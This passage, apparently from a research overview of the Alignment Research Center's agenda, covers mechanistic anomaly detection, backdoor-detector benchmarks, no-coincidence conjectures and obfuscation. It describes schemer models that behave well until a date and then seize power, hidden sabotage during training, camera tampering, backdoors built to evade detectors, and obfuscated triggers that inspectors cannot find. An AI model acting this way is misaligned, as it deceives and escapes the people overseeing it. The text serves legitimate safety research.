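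More simply, developers could try editing the model's activations so that it acts as though the check had passed. Anthropic did something similar when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. But this works only if developers can find the check, and a model could spread it across many parts of its computation.

Both approaches also require someone to suspect what the model's trigger is. ARC concedes that the trigger could be a different puzzle, or an obscure prediction about the future, that the red team never considers. It hopes to learn the trigger from the model itself, by ensuring that the estimate also uses any information the model contains about its future inputs.

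## Detecting good results produced for the wrong reason

A model can also fail in a way that looks like success. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show after each possible plan, and its developers choose a plan whose predicted pictures show the diamond in place. Some of these plans keep robbers out, but others let the diamond be taken and put a picture of it in front of the cameras, which makes the predictions look just as good. The diamond stands for people being safe, and the cameras stand for whatever evidence overseers rely on.

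*Mechanistic anomaly detection* is a proposal to catch such plans by checking whether the pictures look good for the usual reason. Developers using it would not need to know in advance what tampering looks like.

### Checking whether the usual explanation applies

The developers first collect trusted cases, in which they are confident that nobody tampered with the cameras. In many of these, the model predicts a steady image of a diamond. Random pixels would almost never form such an image, so there should be an explanation, π, of how the model's weights produce this prediction. For example, the model might represent a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light into the cameras in the same way.

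The developers check whether π still accounts for the image predicted under a new plan. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video. The image does not change, but the arrangement of atoms is not stable, so π no longer applies and the developers reject the plan.

A real model would have many reasons for predicting a safe diamond, and nobody would know which of them were bad. Christiano's procedure requires only a limit, ε, on how often bad reasons operate in the trusted cases. The developers consider every part of the explanation that can account for at least 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour by itself. If any of these parts fails to account for the new output, they treat the output as suspect. Here is an invented example with ε = 0.1%:

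| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Can a 99.9% explanation omit it? | New output that depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody tried to steal it | 90% | No | Accepted |
| A locked door stopped the robber | 9.94% | No | Accepted |
| A guard dog stopped the robber | 0.05% | Yes | Flagged wrongly |
| Someone tampered with the cameras unnoticed | 0.01% | Yes | Flagged correctly |

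A smaller ε would prevent the false alarm about the guard dog, but only if the developers could be sure that tampering was rarer still. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, told Filan in a 2023 interview that false alarms are manageable when new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. With a million trusted samples, a detector could flag every mechanism that did not appear in them and still raise a false alarm only about once in a million uses.

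### Odd inputs and hidden beliefs

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual objects. In Xu's example, a factory measures its widgets and rejects any that are several standard deviations from the average. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing instead. It should raise an alarm when an ordinary-looking input activates a hidden behaviour, but not when a model uses the method it learned in training to add two numbers larger than any it has seen.

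The proposal grew out of ARC's work on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even when its normal output does not reveal it. Training the model to answer "Is the diamond still there?" may not achieve this, because people can only supply training answers for cases they understand. In those cases, a model that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ when someone has faked the camera images. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to avoid this problem by checking whether the mechanism behind images that show the diamond in place has changed, which does not require the model to report its belief about the diamond.

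Both approaches can work in simple experiments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes on the models' middle layers could still recover the correct answer. An anomaly detector could often flag that a model was in its unreliable mode, though it could not supply the correct answer.

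### Comparing a fast model with a slow one

It is often unclear what should count as an anomaly, so ARC also studies *safe distillation*, which *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes as a variant for cases with a formal specification of what the developers want to know. The specification can be a slow, trusted model T. Developers train a faster model U to give the same answers as T, but U might be a schemer that will give different answers after release. The task is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would give, in about the time it takes to run U. This is a special case of having a slow catastrophe detector, which here runs T and compares its answer with U's.

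This may be possible. U learned to reproduce T's answers, so the information needed to predict them should be somewhere in U's computation, even when U answers differently.

Matolcsi objects that nobody knows how to use T to find that information. Suppose U is a strong chess network and T is a search through every possible continuation. They often choose the same move, but U recognises patterns while T compares astronomically many lines of play. He cannot imagine how to match parts of the network to parts of the search in a way that would explain why they agree, or show when U is losing on purpose. He expects similar trouble if U answers immediately and T writes out long chains of thought, and more trouble if either can use a search engine.

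A detector might not need to match the two models part by part. It could look for U's own judgement of the best move and check whether U played it. But that would mean extracting a belief from U, which is the original problem, and T would contribute little to solving it. T would still be useful for grading, since developers could run T on a sample of cases to see how often a detector was right.

### Tests on planted behaviour

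Other researchers have built detectors without waiting for a definition of a "reason". *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposes this as a complement to ARC's theoretical work. Most experiments use a model with a planted behaviour, so the researchers know which outputs the detector should flag. Researchers usually score detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

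*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to answer accurately when the prompt named Alice and by an unreliable rule when it named Bob. The detector recorded the outputs of a probe at every layer, using only Alice's easy questions, and fitted a normal distribution to them. It then scored each hard question by its distance from the average of those outputs, adjusted for how much they varied in each direction. The detector's AUROC was 0.94.

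The detector might have achieved this just by detecting the name. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that had worked on the original study, made the task harder in its *MAD research update*. It trained Mistral 7B, an open language model, with various Alice-like and Bob-like names, and tested detectors on names that were not in the trusted examples. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. EleutherAI excluded two of the twelve datasets because the model never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently enough.

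EleutherAI compared detectors that use only activations with detectors that use *attribution*, an estimate of how much removing each attention head would change the answer. Attribution is closer to ARC's idea because it measures what produced the output.

| What the detector examines | Best average AUROC, judging each case alone | Best average AUROC, using the whole test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
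| Activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Effects of attention heads on the answer | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The same effects, compared with those on a probe's prediction | 0.85 | 0.86 |

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* acknowledges that none of the new methods consistently beat those that use only activations. Activation-based detection was nearly perfect on most datasets but unreliable on a few, which the averages don't show. In a set of science questions, over 95% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy training examples and over 95% were "false" in the hard test examples, which would make almost any detector unreliable.

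When EleutherAI switched to Llama 3.1 8B, its detectors scored much lower on everything except arithmetic, and *MAD research update 2* called the results discouraging. Detection worked well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, and in Llama they were closer together. So the detectors may have depended on how much a model's activations happened to differ between the two names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) concluded in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They thought the technique might be usable where stakes are low, but not yet where they are high.

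### Shaking the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that does much better on *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input rises and falls. For a new input, it measures the loss against the model's own answer, since the right answer may be unknown. If the model relies on the same weights for two inputs, their losses should move together. An input is suspect if its loss does not move with those of the trusted examples.

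In the faulty toy network, only the weight v affects the training pairs, so changing v changes the losses on (3, 5) and (1, 9) together. The loss on (5, 3) depends only on u, so it has zero correlation with those losses and the method flags (5, 3).

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor. They scored each defence on a scale that rises when it blocks attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on normal images. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had corrupted 5% of the training data, their best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% corrupted, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither helped much.

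The results on language models were stronger:

| What triggers the planted response | Best activation-based detector, AUROC | Keenan and colleagues, AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Gemma 2B) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt (Llama 8B) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A trigger in a model trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.91 | 1.00 |

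The attacker in the last row trained the model to fool other detectors, so that result is less reassuring than it looks. The Alignment Research Center suggested a harder test, in which the defender commits to a method and the attacker then designs a backdoor to beat it. In the image tests, the researchers also chose the alarm threshold that gave the best rating, which a real defender could not do without knowing which inputs were attacks. Keenan and colleagues present the method as a complement to detectors that need less computation, since it has to run the model many times. The method also requires examples for which developers trust the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

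All these detectors fall short of ARC's original idea. They measure how a model behaves on trusted inputs and look for inputs on which it behaves differently, but they do not derive from the weights why the trusted outputs are good. They therefore generalise from samples, which a mechanistic estimate must never do. Planted backdoors may also be unusually easy to find, because an attacker adds them to a model that works without them. A model might instead use the same knowledge and planning to consider tampering with cameras as it uses to consider locking a door.

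### Harmless novelty

Suppose someone repairs the toy network by setting u to 1, so that it gives the right gap for every pair. If the larger number still comes second in every trusted pair, perturbing the weights raises the same alarm on (5, 3) as before, because the first neuron is active on (5, 3) but was never active on a trusted pair. The detector correctly detects a new mechanism, but that mechanism gives the right answer.

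In Matolcsi's version of the problem, a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots. The AI has never seen such a swarm, but it builds its own and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place. It is hard to see why a detector should classify this as "the usual reason" but a hacked camera as unusual. Christiano had already raised the same difficulty, noting that if nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence may look as suspicious as tampering. A commenter on his post argued that important cases typically involve new solutions, since no trusted example could show how a drug normally cures a cancer that nobody has yet cured.

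ARC's researchers expected false alarms mainly in outlandish situations, while Matolcsi feared that a robber bringing a different type of drill would be enough to cause one. He adds that they may not have disagreed about anything definite, because there was no algorithm whose false alarms they could predict.

To catch schemers, the Alignment Research Center says it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people or other systems examine it closely. This could be expensive, and it fails when the examiners cannot tell good behaviour from bad. A more ambitious approach is to require only part of the explanation to be normal. Xu told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but should be in the vault, for whatever reason. A nanobot battle would then be fine as long as the cameras showed the diamond because it was there.

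To separate the two parts, ARC would use a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose each sensor indicates a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the sensors were independent, both would indicate one in a quarter of cases, but both do so in half because they respond to the same diamond. Any good explanation of the trusted cases has to include this common cause. After a nanobot battle, the sensors still agree because of the diamond. If someone has tampered with each sensor separately, the sensors agree for a different reason, which the explanation can omit because it rarely applied in the trusted cases.

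### Tampering that is only half done

A related proposal relies on the tendency of half-finished tampering to leave inconsistent evidence. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan may let the robber take the diamond, but all the cameras will then show an empty vault. If we delete half the steps of a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show a diamond while another shows none. Developers could therefore remove various parts of a proposed plan, use the predictor to forecast what the cameras would show, and reject the plan if the cameras disagreed in any version.

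Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but lists several weaknesses. A plan with 30 steps has about a billion subsets, so developers would need an efficient way to search them, though he expects they could find one. A more serious weakness is that an AI could delegate the tampering. If it hires people for this, deleting the step that hires them cancels all the tampering at once, and no contradiction appears.

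The test can also wrongly reject an honest plan. Suppose the robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends all of them. If half of the AI's defensive steps are deleted, some cameras still work but the robber controls the others, so the pictures conflict. Matolcsi reports that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

ARC hopes to detect delegated tampering by deleting parts of the explanation rather than steps of the plan. The explanation of the faked footage would include separate facts about how the hired people fool each of the two cameras, and deleting only one of these facts would expose the contradiction. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of an honest defence also includes the fact that gravity is constant, and he has no idea what picture would result from deleting that. He supports simpler experiments that disturb a model's inputs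 or activations and look for signs of deception, but these do not require heuristic explanations.

### The schemer's usual reason

Suppose a model's rule is to behave well until day 50 and then seize power. Its developers train it for 40 days and use it for 60. One could say that the model acts for the same reason every day, to gain power in the long run, and that its betrayal on day 50 is therefore not an anomaly.

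Xu answers that an explanation of the model's good behaviour has to mention the check on the date. Someone reading the weights would find that the model never seized power in training because the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation fails. Christiano gave a similar answer to a commenter in 2022. If a model always decides to tell the truth in training, an explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for all the training behaviour. That explanation cannot account for a later lie, so the detector flags the lie.

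This is a reasonable answer for a schemer that behaved perfectly in training. But the same rule could flag a model that sees the year 2024 for the first time, an example Xu raised himself. The detector has to ignore changed facts that don't affect whether the output is good, and nobody has specified how. Matolcsi also points out that a schemer might have committed small acts of sabotage in training that nobody noticed. The supposedly trusted data would then contain examples of betrayal. If these were rarer than ε, Christiano's procedure could still exclude them, but the developers would have to choose ε without knowing how many there were.

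### An idea without a definition

Even a perfect explanation would not help if nobody could efficiently tell which mechanism produced a given result. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from late 2022, illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, we choose a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes for every choice of a, because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a factor of 561. It passes for a different reason from the primes, but the test result does not show this.

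Better tests do separate primes from composite numbers that pass as primes, but mathematicians did not find those tests until the 1970s. Christiano knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that were impossible to tell apart efficiently. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim that developers can always tell such mechanisms apart efficiently is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim is false, mechanistic anomaly detection cannot be enough by itself, and human-readable interpretability would face the same obstacle.

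One commenter called the approach unfalsifiable because no counterexample is possible if a model "knows" that the diamond is gone exactly when the usual explanation fails. Christiano replied that researchers could look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors while every explanation of its training behaviour still applies. They could also test any finished algorithm on backdoors. The second check would be more convincing, but it requires the algorithm.

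In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still had no method for detecting when a model produces good results for the wrong reason. ARC's Michael Winer wrote that the hope of finding one sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. He could not begin to say how the method would work, and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. He believes a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, and many of his colleagues remain optimistic. But he lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan, and says it is "mostly on the back burner" while they try to understand why models achieve a low loss.

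## Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

ARC's plans for estimating rare failures and detecting tampering assume that the explanations they rely on exist. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano calls this a bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and he thinks it is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to ARC's other main bet, that finding those explanations is tractable.

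### Coincidences in mathematics

Nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians are confident that it does. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) asks what justifies this confidence. He argues that any bias in the digits would have a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits, where nobody has found one. His argument relies on what he calls the *no-coincidence principle*, which says that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

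One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925. A random number would be this close to a whole number only once or twice in a trillion tries, and there are nowhere near a trillion formulas as simple as this one. Number theory explains the closeness by showing that the number equals 640,320³ + 744 plus a series of extremely small terms.

A pattern can have an explanation without having a proof. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. Odd primes leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in a count of the primes up to a given number, slightly more usually leave 3. Of the odd primes up to 100, 13 leave a remainder of 3 and 11 leave a remainder of 1. The heuristic explanation is that primes and their powers, counted together, split evenly between the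 two remainders. The squares of odd primes all leave 1, so slightly fewer of the primes themselves do. When Neyman wrote, the only proof of the bias assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

A true statement can also lack a proof without being a coincidence. Writing for the website Edge, the physicist Freeman Dyson said he believed that reversing the digits of a power of two never produces a power of five, and that this is unprovable. If the digits of large powers behave randomly, a match between two of them is extremely unlikely, so only a match would need a special reason.

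Christiano extends the argument to physics and computer science. For example, simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or a search method that someone expected to work 1% of the time might work 99% of the time. He says people have eventually understood the result in essentially every such case well enough to predict it by analysis. He also says physicists who meet an unexplained phenomenon will keep assigning graduate students to it until it makes sense.

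### Does the record apply to trained networks?

This record consists of phenomena that people noticed, could describe briefly and thought worth studying. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger writes that the belief that every coincidence has a reason is unproved, unprovable and taken for granted. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that mathematicians' success in finding reasons is surprising, given results in complexity theory about the difficulty of proof. They may succeed so often partly because they choose problems that have reasons to find.

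The Hadamard conjecture may be an exception. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places, and the conjecture says that one exists for every size divisible by 4. If we treat the pairs of rows as unrelated, the expected number of such grids of size 100 is about 2^(−8,000), yet mathematicians have constructed one. Matolcsi reports in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC found simple heuristic arguments for nearly all the famous theorems and conjectures it examined, but not for this one. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found, which Matolcsi called an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

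Gowers limits the principle to "natural" statements, roughly those without arbitrary constants, but a statement about a trained network may contain a trillion such constants.

ARC's Hilton suggests measuring a statement's complexity instead of asking whether it is natural. He was replying to a commenter who argued that the best explanation for most true statements is just that someone checked them. Ten bits are enough to specify any one of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true, and none of those needs a reason. But Hilton expects there to be a reason when a coincidence takes n bits to specify and its probability is far below 2^(−n). Six 9s in a row appear within the first 800 digits of π. The chance of some digit repeating six times that early is a little under 1%, and Gowers considers the run surprising, but not enough to demand an explanation.

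How this test applies to a neural network depends on how we describe the network. Listing a trillion weights takes so many bits that some of the possible settings would do well at almost any task by luck. But Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center points out that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to specify AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. Given such a short description, its skill is far too unlikely to be a coincidence. Language models are a harder case because a description of how developers made one has to include the training text.

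I would therefore be wrong to treat the mathematical record as a representative sample of what training produces.

Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, whether or not anyone could explain it. But it builds a network through many small changes, most of which had to lower the loss when they were made, so a behaviour is unlikely to come from one huge coincidence across the weights. Christiano's view that networks differ from other computations only in their complexity is plausible, but the existing evidence cannot establish it.

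### A conjecture about scrambled circuits

The informal principle is hard to argue about, so ARC proposed a precise version that someone could refute. It concerns *reversible circuits*, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. A random circuit has n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the bits into n groups of three and applies a randomly chosen gate to each group. There are 8! = 40,320 possible gates, one for each way of rearranging the eight possible three-bit strings.

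The coincidence, called P(C), is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end this way. If the circuit C scrambles them thoroughly, each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that also does. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

| n | Inputs ending in n zeros | Expected outputs ending in n zeros | Chance of none |
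| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1% |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | about 10^(−14) |
| 10 | about 1 million | 1,024 | about 10^(−445) |

For n = 20, there are fewer than 2^(232,000) circuits of this kind, and the chance of the coincidence is about 2^(−1,500,000), so we should not expect even one of them to have the property by luck. Some circuits do have it, but for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

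ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture* says that such a reason always exists and that a computer can check it. More precisely, there is an algorithm V, the verifier, that reads a circuit C and a string π, which plays the part of the explanation. V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. It meets two conditions:

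- For every circuit C with the property, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

V does not have to establish that the property holds. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Then only 2^n cases matter, each with a 2^(−n) chance of ending in zeros, so the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. V should accept an explanation that describes this structure, even though most circuits with this structure lack the property.

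ARC's earlier attempts show why the conjecture has this unusual form. In one, ARC sought explanations of why an ordinary circuit always outputs 1, but a verifier could ignore the explanation and test the circuit on a few random inputs. Low training loss, which ARC most wants to explain, would be a poor test case for the same reason. Another concerned networks of points and lines with far more triangles than chance would produce. ARC proved a no-coincidence principle for that case but concluded that triangle counting was too simple to be informative.

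### Why 99%, and what would refute it

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. For example, an input that makes a circuit D output 1 is a short proof that such an input exists, but there may be no short proof that none exists.

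We can divide the 3n bits into three equal parts, x, y and z, and build a reversible circuit that changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros only if D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when no x makes D output 1. An error-free V would give a short proof that D never outputs 1 for every D where this is true, so NP would equal coNP.

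Like most complexity theorists, ARC doubts that NP equals coNP. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers explain why it is much easier for V to rule out structure in 99% of random circuits than in all of them. Nearly all random strings have about as many zeros as ones, but a few do not. V can similarly flag an unusual mix of gates as possible structure, as long as it flags no more than 1% of random circuits. The exact figure may not matter much, because *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

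Direct evidence for the conjecture is limited. Neyman reports that when ARC randomly generated small circuits with the property, the structure responsible for it was obvious on inspection. ARC expects the same of large circuits mostly because of the intuition the conjecture was meant to test.

Refuting the conjecture requires showing that every possible V fails, either by missing circuits that have the property or by accepting too many random ones. A single strange circuit would not be enough, because someone could build a verifier that recognises it. One commenter argued that nobody could prove that every V fails, since a proof that a whole family of circuits has the property could serve as π for each member. Neyman replied that this argument rules out only constructive refutations. Someone might show that every V misses some circuit without identifying which one.

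ARC also suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because nobody could completely rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. Researchers might still find a particular V that convinces them the conjecture is true.

### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, moved the question closer to AI. They first needed random networks that scramble their inputs as thoroughly as random circuits do. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they showed that outputs for different inputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU does not, because its average is about 0.40, but subtracting that average fixes the problem. Suppose two inputs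 start with a correlation of 0.5:

| Activation function | After one more layer | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus its average | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture uses tanh, a smooth function that also averages zero, in networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that none of the 2^n inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. As before, a verifier should accept an explanation for every network with this property and for at most 1% of random networks. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

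As printed, however, the property is not rare. Each of the 2^n inputs has a 2^(−n) chance of giving n negative outputs, so the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input, and no verifier could accept all of those networks while accepting only 1% of random ones. Checking only half of the outputs would fix this, since the expected number would rise to 2^(n/2). Even then, the conjecture would be about random networks and their rare exceptions, and it would not show that training produces networks with short explanations.

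### After the mathematical results of late 2026

None of the AI-produced theorems of October to early December 2026 appears to have settled either conjecture. The closest is OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. Under the hypothesis, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, N. The new algorithm takes 2^(o(N)) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than N.

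This is still far from polynomial time, and it does not provide the short proofs that NP = coNP would require. It may not even help with checking ARC's property. A random circuit in ARC's conjecture has n³ gates, so expressing the question as a 3-SAT problem takes on the order of n³ variables. A running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n³ can still have an exponent much larger than 2n, the exponent for trying every relevant input.

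P versus NP remains open. A proof that P = NP would make ARC's conjecture true for an uninteresting reason, because the verifier V could check the property directly and ignore the explanation π. Many researchers had trusted the refuted hypothesis partly because nobody had found a faster method, and the refutation weakens this kind of argument on both sides. The same caution applies to the belief that NP differs from coNP, and to the belief that a pattern has no explanation because nobody has found one.

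### Programs that hide how they work

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation, someone may be able to hide it. Cryptographers study *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is incomprehensible. Winer describes the worry as code that reveals nothing to an efficient observer beyond its input-output behaviour. He cites a slightly weaker formal notion. Under the definition in Jain, Lin and Sahai's *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, no efficient observer can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and running time and give the same output on every input.

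This is enough to hide a dangerous trigger. Let G be a function that stretches a secret of 128 random bits into 256 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Program A always behaves well. Program B stores a 256-bit string y and behaves well unless its input contains a secret s with G(s) = y.

1. If y is truly random, there is almost certainly no such s, because G can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. B then always behaves well, so its obfuscated version is indistinguishable from A's.
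2. If someone chooses s and sets y = G(s), B has a working trigger. But no efficient test can distinguish this y from a random one, so the obfuscated B still looks like the obfuscated A.

An inspector with the complete code therefore cannot tell the safe program from the dangerous one. Testing does not help either, because nobody would guess s.

Obfuscation does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture. The explanation can consist of the original program, the reason it behaves as it does, and the random choices made by the obfuscator. A verifier can repeat the obfuscation with those choices and check that it gets the same code. So a short explanation exists, but nobody can efficiently recover it from the obfuscated program.

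The argument assumes that obfuscation is secure. Jain and colleagues base their construction on other cryptographic assumptions, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not by itself provide an efficient attack on those assumptions. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings affect obfuscation.

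ARC's answer, as Winer plans it, is to monitor training and record each new structure as it enters the weights, so that the explanation includes whatever the model learns. If training taught a model to recognise a trigger, the record would show this before anything could hide it. It also seems unlikely that gradient descent would produce strong obfuscation by accident, since it is hard to tell which small change would improve obfuscated code. A malicious developer could produce it deliberately, and so might a capable model that writes its successor's code.

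The reply concedes that explanations may exist but be out of reach for anyone who has only the finished weights. Winer says cryptographic arguments suggest it would be "completely infeasible" to extract everything a model has learned from its weights alone. Someone who downloads a model, or a regulator inspecting one, would then have no guarantee of finding a hidden mechanism. Matolcsi asks what would happen if a company were still building on a base model from 2024, whose early training ARC never observed. He thinks ARC accepts that this could make its plan fail unless the company trained a new model from scratch.

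Someone with a complete log of training could reproduce the weights without understanding the network or knowing what it will do on a new input. ARC still needs a way to recognise structure in the log and use it in an estimate. Winer admits that ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understands, and says that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

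## How far explanations have been found

Since 2025, ARC has judged its explanations by whether estimates derived from them are at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Its methods pass this test easily on wide, shallow networks with random weights, but they pass on only the very smallest trained networks.

### The matching sampling principle

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always pass this test, given suitable advice about the network's structure. The Alignment Research Center formulates it for a network whose input has two parts, c and x. Someone picks c at random, and the task is to estimate the network's average output over x. According to the conjecture, every network design M has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π, such that for every ε above zero

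E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| M_θ(c, x) | The output of the network with weights θ |
| c | The context, which stays fixed during each estimate |
| x | The part of the input that varies, over which we want the average |
| π | The explanation, which serves as advice to the estimator |
| ε | The error tolerance; sampling would use 1/ε² runs of the network |
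| G(θ, π, c, ε) | The estimate |
| E_c, E_x | Averages over random c and random x |
| Var_x | The variance of the output as x varies |

π can be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. G can take at most a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs of the network, and it must be mechanistic. The right-hand side of the formula is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets the computation of roughly 10,000 runs and has to be as accurate as 10,000 samples.

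Sampling itself meets every requirement except the last, so the conjecture depends on the loosely defined word "mechanistic".

ARC believes the conjecture because of the idea behind the no-coincidence principle, with π describing the structure responsible for a circuit's behaviour. In the circuit that averages 0.49 where a naive calculation gives 0.5, several gates might reuse the same inputs, and π could describe the resulting correlation. Or the output might depend only on the first ten input bits and happen to be 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no reason for the 49%, but π can identify the ten bits, and G can then check all 1,024 cases.

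If G can check only 512 of them, it can assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. Because the advantage can be this small, ARC conjectures only that G can match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling would do much better on highly structured networks.

ARC needs that hope to come true, because an estimator that only matches sampling is not accurate enough for rare failures. Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a billion and G can use as much computation as 10,000 runs. The formula then allows a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is over 300 times the true probability, so an estimator that always answered zero would satisfy the formula.

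### Keeping the answer out of the advice

ARC's first version of the principle had no context c. A trivial π could satisfy it by containing the network's average output, which G would copy without using any of the network's structure.

With a context c, G has to answer a different question each time. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, too many for π to list an answer for each. For a chess program, c could be the starting position and x the random choices made during a game. π would then have to capture something about how the program plays, since it could not list a win rate for every position.

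The formula limits only the average error over random contexts, so G can be badly wrong in a few of them. ARC accepts this and promises accuracy only on questions that nobody has chosen adversarially. This could be a problem for its training plan, in which an adversary searches for the inputs most likely to make a model fail, because the same search could find inputs on which G is wrong.

### Explaining a network while it trains

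Developers can only use an explanation they can find, so ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle adds two algorithms. The training algorithm T takes a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the choice of training data at each step, and produces the finished weights θ. The explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and produces the explanation π, and its running time can be at most a constant multiple of T's. The error bound averages over seeds as well as contexts.

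E would run alongside training. If it took as long as T, it would double the cost of training, which ARC calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe. But a constant multiple could also be 100, and few developers would pay that much if their competitors did not.

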